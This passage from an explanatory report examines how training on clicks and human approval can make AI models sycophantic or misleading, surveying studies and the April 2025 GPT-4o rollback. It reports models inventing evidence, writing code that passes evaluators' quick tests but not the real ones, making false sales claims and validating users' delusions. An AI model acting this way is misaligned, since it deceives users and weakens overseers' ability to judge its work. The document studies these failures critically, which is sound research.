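Buyers who wanted human work may have been worse off. The average quality of new pictures made without AI rose, probably because weaker artists left, but the quality of the ones buyers bought did not clearly rise. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the large number of AI pictures made good human ones harder to find. In the 2026 version, they add that AI pictures tend to have similar characteristics, which may limit how much they benefit buyers.

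### When an advertisement's clicks mislead

An advertiser can learn more than other buyers of design, because the platform that shows an advertisement also counts the clicks. The Halloween brief included a discount code, SPOOKY20. With a different code on each version, the client could have counted the orders each one brought in.

To find out whether the version people like best also performs best, the shop has to collect ratings first and then run all the versions, including those people disliked. A shop that runs only its favourite doesn't learn how the others would have performed. It also has to show the versions to similar people. If the platform shows one version mostly to keen cooks, that version may get more clicks because of its audience rather than its design.

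Clicks are much easier to compare than sales. Suppose 1% of the people who see the knife shop's advertisement click on it, and 2% of those who click buy a knife. To detect a one-tenth improvement reliably, the shop needs to show each version about 160,000 times if it measures the click rate, and about 8 million times if it measures sales. At $5 per thousand showings, the click test costs about $1,600 and the sales test about $82,000, though the sales during the test would pay for some of this. A small shop will therefore tend to choose its advertisements by clicks, even if the owner knows that sales are what matter.

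Whether this is a good choice depends on how the winning version attracts clicks. Suppose the shop pays 50 cents per click and earns $30 on each knife before advertising costs. It shows two ads 100,000 times each, one with a plain photograph of the knife and one with a dramatic AI picture that makes the knife look like part of a large set.

| Version | Clicks | Share of visitors who buy | Sales | Profit after advertising |
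|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $100 |
| AI picture, visitors disappointed | 1,500 | 1% | 15 | −$300 |
| AI picture, visitors as likely to buy | 1,500 | 2% | 30 | $150 |

If a fraction q of visitors buy, each click earns the shop 30q − 0.50 dollars on average. The shop loses money if fewer than one visitor in 60 buys, and attracting more of these visitors increases the loss. If the AI picture is more attractive but equally accurate, q stays the same and the extra clicks are worth having. Click rates are therefore a good proxy for comparing honest advertisements, but they are poor at detecting misleading ones. An agency that earns a bonus for clicks has a reason to prefer the misleading picture, and a model trained directly on clicks could learn to make such pictures without anyone asking for them.

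Even sales can overstate an advertisement's value. Some of the 20 people who bought after seeing the plain photograph may have been looking for the shop anyway. If six of them would have bought without the advertisement, it added only 14 sales, worth $420, but cost $500. The shop could check this by randomly splitting people into two groups, showing the advertisement to only one, and comparing the share of each group that bought a knife. But an agency that takes credit for all 20 sales has little reason to suggest this test.

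## What happens when models are trained on people's approval?

A shop owner who accepts a polished but wrong article makes one mistake, but when a developer trains a model on thousands of such judgements, a slight preference among the judges can become something the model does almost every time.

### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Suppose a model can answer a question about knife sharpening with either a plain right answer or a polished wrong one, and raters who see both pick the polished one 60% of the time. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, in which the chance that raters prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

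P(raters prefer the wrong answer) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_wrong − r_right))

Equal scores give 50%. To give 60%, the wrong answer's score has to be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), which is 0.405, or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the model to score well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual objective as the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training. With the best possible trade-off between the two, the trained model gives an answer y with probability

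π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives that answer, and ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more a difference in scores shifts the odds. If β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each answer half the time, the odds of the wrong answer become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time.

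To see where the formula comes from, let p be the probability of the wrong answer. Increasing p raises the average score at a rate of 0.405 and the penalty at a rate of β ln(p/(1 − p)). The model gains by increasing p until the two rates are equal, which happens when the odds of the wrong answer reach 58 to 1.

| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Trained model's wrong answers, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, but the reference model gave the wrong answer only 1% of the time |
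|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 7% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 37% |

As the first row shows, raters who choose wrongly four times in ten can still train a model that is wrong only 2% of the time. Training amplifies the majority's choice, whether right or wrong, so frequent mistakes by raters do much less harm than a consistent lean towards the wrong answer.

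The 98% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. It assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, and that training reaches the optimum, although developers usually stop earlier. The choice of β is also arbitrary unless we know the scale of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it.

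### Do raters lean towards agreement?

If raters favour answers that agree with the user, training on their approval could make models sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters do favour such answers, using a public collection of preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater preferred an answer.

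No feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. In the example above, if the two answers differed only in whether they agreed with the user, a 56% preference for the agreeing answer would lead the trained model to give it 92% of the time. A false answer that agrees with the user gains from one feature and loses from the other, so we can't tell from the small effects which answer raters would prefer.

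Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favoured the agreeing answer, because it gave reasons, which the correction did not, and the researchers had selected it from 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer. For the hardest misconceptions, though, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time, so training would have pushed the model towards agreement on nearly half of them. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

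Training Claude 2 against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, but using it to pick the highest-scoring of several answers from an earlier model reduced two of the three kinds tested. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage of training, so human approval wasn't the only cause.

Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid claims from invalid ones in three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The paper subtracts the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable.

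| Preference data | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site who compared two models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall lean is small, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. The crowdworkers favoured agreement mostly where the user was right, but on moral and interpersonal questions the Chatbot Arena users favoured it more strongly when the user was wrong. This is a bad sign for markets, since the Chatbot Arena users were using the models themselves and are the closest of the three groups to customers. But the collections also contain different questions and answers, which may explain part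 of the difference.

Raters may also reward an agreeable tone more than actual agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in preference data. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

### When training makes mistakes harder to catch

A wrong answer about sharpening can win approval without flattering anyone, as long as it looks right while the reader is judging it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing, using two tasks where they could check the answers.

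In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer using the passage and the model's argument, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators judged work from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

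Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and once with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had noticed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which is close to training a freelancer to pass a client's quick inspection.

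| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong work that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the work became hardly any more correct. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

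The trained question-answering model still invented evidence, but the evidence was more believable and its arguments contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly laid out.

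Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with an accurate reward, which the model received only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness rose, and evaluators accepted wrong work far less often than after the original training. But their approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the reward gave no credit for better explanations, so the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "not sure". A buyer who compared the two models by approval would probably have chosen the misleading one.

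The models were small and are now old, so these rates don't describe current products. The question-answering task may also have favoured persuasion, because Wen and colleagues list the model's training input as the question and the two options, without the passage. A model has little chance of finding the right answer from those alone. This limitation doesn't explain the programming result, where the model had the full problem.

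### Reward models add biases of their own

The 98% example assumed that the reward model matched the raters' judgments exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between reward models and human raters. The study covered length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to increase one feature and keep the rest the same, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models and the choices of three AI judges.

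The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were much closer to people on flattery.

The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because people who know a subject use its terms. Wang and colleagues argue that combining many human criteria into one score favours features that are easy to detect. A reward model could then learn to reward jargon even when the knowledge is missing. Vagueness has a further advantage because a vague statement is hard to prove wrong. A knife-sharpening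 article that tells readers to choose "an angle that suits the knife" contains no error, but it doesn't tell them which angle to use.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected some of this by retraining the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far.

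Correcting one flaw in a reward can also introduce another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model against a standard reward model and subtracted points for every extra word. The answers became shorter, but they also sounded more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Some of the effect may occur simply because qualifications take up words. A short article on sharpening, for example, has less room to explain which knives need a different angle. As in the multitask model, rewarding one visible quality less shifts effort toward whatever is still rewarded, which may not be the quality the buyer wants.

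Developers can easily miss that a bias has moved to another quality of the answers instead of disappearing. They often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the model trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a developer can't tell from any score on the fixed set whether a bias has gone or moved, even if they know the true quality of every answer. To tell, a developer has to examine the retrained model's own answers and measure other qualities besides the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

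When AI judges replace human raters, the developer's instructions to the judge become another source of bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a judge whose scoring guide emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than one whose judge had been told to play these values down. The researchers had picked values likely to increase wrongful agreement; randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

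### Training on simulated customers

A company cares more about which answer sells than which one paid raters think is better, so it could train a model directly on customers' choices. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Llama and Qwen, which wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages at a time and explained their choices. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's explanations too.

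The paper's abstract reports 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Nobody bought or voted for anything, so the gains in sales, votes and engagement are the percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. The sales and election pairs each combine results from different training runs. The table below pairs results from the same run, using the training that included explanations.

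| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six runs, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased. The rise for Llama's sales pitches is uncertain, because three gradings of the untrained model's pitches gave deception rates from 1.8% to 2.5%. But when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, Llama's rate rose more, from 2.4% to 3.6%. With that audience, election disinformation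 didn't rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Deception contributed little to Llama's success in sales. Training made about one more pitch in 300 deceptive. Even if each of those pitches turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Unless the AI grader missed a lot of deception, a seller could have removed the false claims and kept most of the improvement. For Qwen's social media posts, deception could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained.

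El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people by asking which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This supports the simulation as a model of first impressions, but the test didn't cover what happens after the sale. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A customer who received a hard plastic case might return it and leave a bad review, which the simulated audience couldn't do because it never received a product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise false claims because they have other sources of information.

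### Training on real clicks

Meta trained a model called AdLlama on the behaviour of real audiences, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. The model was trained for Meta's advertising tool, which suggests variations on an advertiser's text and lets the advertiser choose which ones to run. The researchers collected past advertisements that had run with several texts but the same picture and target audience. They paired these texts, treated the one with the higher click rate as the preferred one, and trained a reward model on the pairs. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly.

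The company tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. It randomly gave each one either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 1 to 13% for the increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions more. The extra variations may also have helped raise the click rate, because they gave Facebook more texts to choose from.

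Clicks are better evidence about a market than a rater's opinion, because thousands of people may see one advertisement, and they click for their own reasons, without being paid to judge the text. Training on clicks also didn't reduce the advertisers' approval, so the two signals were apparently consistent here.

Jiang and colleagues used clicks as the training signal because they considered purchases too rare to give a clear one. An advertiser that gets 6.7% more clicks sells more unless the share of visitors who buy falls by over 6%, and the experiment can't show whether it fell that much.

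The advertiser's approval still matters, because a text that would sell well earns nothing if the advertiser rejects it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could weight each text's click rate by the chance that an advertiser will select it. This would make the tool more useful, but the reward would again depend partly on the advertiser's first impression.

### How far a paid rater resembles a client

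Most of the experiments above used paid raters or evaluators, so how much the results show about markets depends on whether clients judge work the same way.

| | Paid rater | Owner of the knife shop |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three or four minutes in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for $1 | Two minutes |
| Whose request it is | Usually a stranger's | The owner's |
| What they compare | Two answers side by side | Often a single draft with their own expectations |
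| Cost of a mistake | Little or nothing, or a lost bonus | The fee, and perhaps some customers |
| Later results | Never sees them | Can see them by checking |
| If others disagree | The developer pools the judgements | Can still hire a different writer |

The shop owner most resembles the evaluators when the text is delivered, because both are short of time and judge it without seeing its effects. Wen and colleagues hired their evaluators on a marketplace where clients also hire writers, gave them more time than the shop owner takes, provided the passage they needed and paid them extra for being right. If these evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers, a hurried owner without a sharpening manual would probably do the same.

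An owner who sells knives may notice a wrong angle that a stranger would miss, and has more reason to check an expensive job carefully. But the owner may also be easier to flatter. In the misconception experiment, the raters didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, and Sharma and colleagues expected this to make their judgements more reliable. An owner who already thinks one angle suits every knife has to accept a correction of their own opinion.

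Higher stakes don't clearly reduce people's lean towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that as the user's claim became more consequential, this lean fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the crowdworkers but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's users.

The comparison between raters and clients fails almost completely once the advice has been used, because raters never learn whether it worked. Experiments with raters are therefore better evidence about which work clients accept than about which products they keep paying for.

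Clients in a freelance market can also choose separately. If 60% of shop owners prefer the polished article and 40% want the accurate one, each can hire a writer who will provide it. But if a developer pools their judgements to train one model, as in the example with β = 0.1, the model gives every owner the polished article 98% of the time. Owners who want the accurate one would have to find a model trained on other people's judgements, or on something other than approval.

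## Do people choose and keep using AI that flatters them?

Unlike paid raters, customers can stop using a product, so flattery makes a developer money only if the people who enjoy it also come back. OpenAI inadvertently tested this in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals that measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. For an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been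 limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI didn't have one in its release process |

The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, and a model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should score well on them.

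OpenAI then released the update, rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone, because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

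Short-term approval had favoured the worse model twice, in training and then in the trial. But users' complaints helped reverse the decision within four days of the first release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanks the people who spoke up and says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The complaints don't show that most users disliked the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if only one in 10,000 had complained, that would have been 50,000 people. The trial and the complaints could both have been accurate if most users mildly preferred the new version and a minority found it unbearable. Thumbs ratings count both groups equally, while public complaints come mainly from people with strong feelings. OpenAI published no figures on usage or cancellations that weekend, so the episode is better evidence that bad publicity can make a developer change course than that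 lost sales can.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even if user trials look good. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

### Users who came back

Later reporting suggests that OpenAI was already tracking a slower signal than thumbs ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. In principle, tracking return rates could discourage flattery, since the rates would fall if users tired of it and left. But according to the investigation, OpenAI made ChatGPT more agreeable to increase use.

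The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Somebody who talks to a chatbot all day because it confirms a delusion raises its return rate, so this measure can count serious harm as success. But these cases can't show how typical users respond to flattery.

Other users wanted an old model back. *Position* notes that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold, and refers to users who mourned GPT-4o after GPT-5 arrived. These users had presumably grown attached to a different version from the one OpenAI withdrew in April, which few people had used for more than four days. They may also have missed GPT-4o's familiar style or how it handled particular tasks, so their protest is only weak evidence of demand for flattery.

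### Affirmation or condemnation

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the demand for affirmation in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded somebody, with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two chatbots. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both used GPT-4o, but one had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and unacceptable.

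| Participant's answer on a seven-point scale | Difference with the affirming chatbot |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 (9%) |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 (13%) |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 (10%) |

The other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, had similar results. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and about 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't measurably reduce its influence on their judgement.

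People thus preferred the advice that made them less likely to apologise. Whether that advice also served them worse depends on who was at fault. Reddit users had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong in all of the imagined disputes. But nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, and one chatbot had instructions to condemn the user in every case. Some participants may have disliked that chatbot because it was unfair.

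The study also had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The 13% difference is therefore the effect of replacing a chatbot that condemns users with one that affirms them, a choice no developer is likely to face. Even the condemning chatbot did fairly well, since the reported figures imply that people rated their likelihood of using it again at about 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for the affirming one.

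*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in politics, using three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. PsyPost reports that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, and that the researchers concluded that people prefer such chatbots and fail to notice the sycophancy. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, people enjoyed chatbots less, and were less inclined to use them again, when the chatbots were instructed to disagree. This again shows that disagreement is unpopular, but not necessarily that people want extra flattery.

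People's intentions after one conversation may not last. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, covers five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI gives people immediate emotional support, and that dealing with other people then comes to feel harder and less satisfying. If so, flattery could keep people using a chatbot by making other people less attractive as an alternative, even if users never come to like the chatbot more.

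### Approval in real conversations

Experiments can't show whether people reward such behaviour when they use AI for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using conversations between users and Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could lead users to false beliefs, if they hand their moral judgements over to the AI, or if they let it make decisions that should depend on their own values. An AI classifier examined 1.5 million conversations and found severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, in fewer than one in a thousand.

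The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was the same across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people give more generous ratings when they discuss certain subjects, such as relationships.

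When there were signs that harm had already happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Interactions like these, in which users had acted against their own values, got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But interactions in which users had adopted a false belief still got more than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and most of them still believed the theories.

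These results fit the idea that users punish only the faults they discover. However, part of the contrast comes from the method. The classifier often recognised harmful actions because the user expressed regret, and such users will naturally give bad ratings, while those who had adopted false beliefs mostly had no regrets.

Disempowerment potential is also broader than flattery, since it includes writing a complete break-up message on request. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism only where the risk was a false belief. The ratings come from users who chose to give them, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

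Developers don't have to train a model directly on users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. The reward model therefore didn't show the strong lean towards disempowering answers found in users' ratings, but it didn't reduce disempowerment either.

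### When extra flattery didn't sell

Economists have found less reason to worry. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, and how many dull counting tasks to do for 25 cents each. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Each participant faced all three conditions, on different decisions.

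The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the arguments it raised supported the way the user was already leaning, and it agreed with users and flattered them on all 30 tasks. If people took what it said at face value, those inclined to do many counting tasks would decide to do even more, and those inclined to do few would do even fewer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected people with opposite leanings to move further apart.

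Instead, their choices moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together. People who decided alone were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the chatbot closed roughly a fifth of the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, it also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. The most likely reason is that 38% of its arguments still pointed the other way, and it also supplied useful facts. Users may also discount flattery they expect. The knife shop owner, knowing that chatbots praise nearly every draft, might ignore the praise and focus on the one criticism.

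The more sycophantic version, with 77% supporting arguments, removed nearly all of this benefit. The gap between people with opposite leanings was about as large as if they had decided alone.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later conversation. A few, chosen at random, got what they asked for, which gave participants some reason to answer honestly. The experiment also randomised the underlying model, so the effect of flattery can be compared with the effect of a newer model.

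| Participants' response | More sycophantic instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again (65% on average) | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the main consumer models of September 2026. All of them raised more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The share of supporting arguments has shown no upward trend since 2024. It fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, and given the uncertainty in that estimate, a rise of more than about 1.3 points a year is unlikely.

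### What the result supports

The 1.5-point fall in demand is significant only at the 10% level, and its plausible range runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 0.1. This is weak evidence that people avoid extra flattery, but quite strong evidence that the extra flattery didn't attract them, because even the top of that range is a tiny gain. A developer would have gained much more by switching to the newer model.

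The experiment didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than usual, which matters more than the significance level. Conlon and Schwardmann say that people may like sycophancy and already be getting about as much as they want. Suppose demand for a chatbot rises with flattery up to some point and then falls. Companies that test their models on users would settle near that point, where a little more flattery barely changes demand. We would then expect small effects like the experiment's. In that case, finding that people don't want more flattery would mean that the market already gives them the amount that satisfies them.

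People may be satisfied with more sycophancy than is good for their decisions. Between the ordinary and the more sycophantic chatbot, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments reduced the convergence of people's choices by about 0.012 standard deviations. If the same rate held for less sycophantic chatbots, one that gave equal numbers of arguments on both sides would bring people's choices about 0.14 standard deviations closer together than the ordinary one did. Convergence isn't always better, since a generous person and a thrifty one should give different amounts to a stranger. But on tasks with a correct answer, people might well decide better with the balanced chatbot and still choose the flattering one, though nobody in the experiment had that choice.

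Participants also chose a chatbot for just one more short conversation, which was free. A subscriber pays every month and may have time to notice that the praise is worthless, or to become attached to it. Participants gave their ratings right after deciding, mostly before they could learn how the decision had turned out. In this respect the ratings resemble a client's approval at delivery, and they show that such approval doesn't always go to the more flattering option.

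The survey of 102 models has different limitations. It covers only first replies about investments, wages and similar decisions. It also counts a reply as balanced if the reply raised no relevant argument, which happened in about 27% of cases. A model could have become more flattering about users' writing or quarrels without affecting this measure.

### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

Developers may also make a model more sycophantic when they are only trying to make it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the AI's answers in real conversations more warmly, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten answers and compared them with the original versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

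| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |

If the shop's owner mentions an awful week and says that one sharpening angle suits every knife, a warm model is therefore more likely than the original to agree. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the damage.

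The warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, their error rates ended up between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than before. But the training rewarded only style. A developer who also rewarded correct answers might get a model that was both warm and accurate, so the experiment doesn't prove that warmth has to reduce accuracy.

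It isn't clear that warmth attracts customers. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. Agreement with the user affected how people rated the reply's quality and whether they would use the chatbot again, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either. A developer who trains for warmth could lose accuracy and gain little, although the effect of a friendly tone might build up over months of use.

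### Where the studies conflict

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways, which makes their studies hard to compare. Experiments on demand for flattering AI are also hard to compare, but some of their apparent disagreement disappears if we put them on the same scale. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and Conlon and Schwardmann designed their ordinary chatbot to resemble ChatGPT. Both studies therefore include roughly the level of flattery people already get.

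| Study | Condemns the user | Balanced | Usual level of flattery | More than usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Less wanted | Not tested | More wanted | Not tested |
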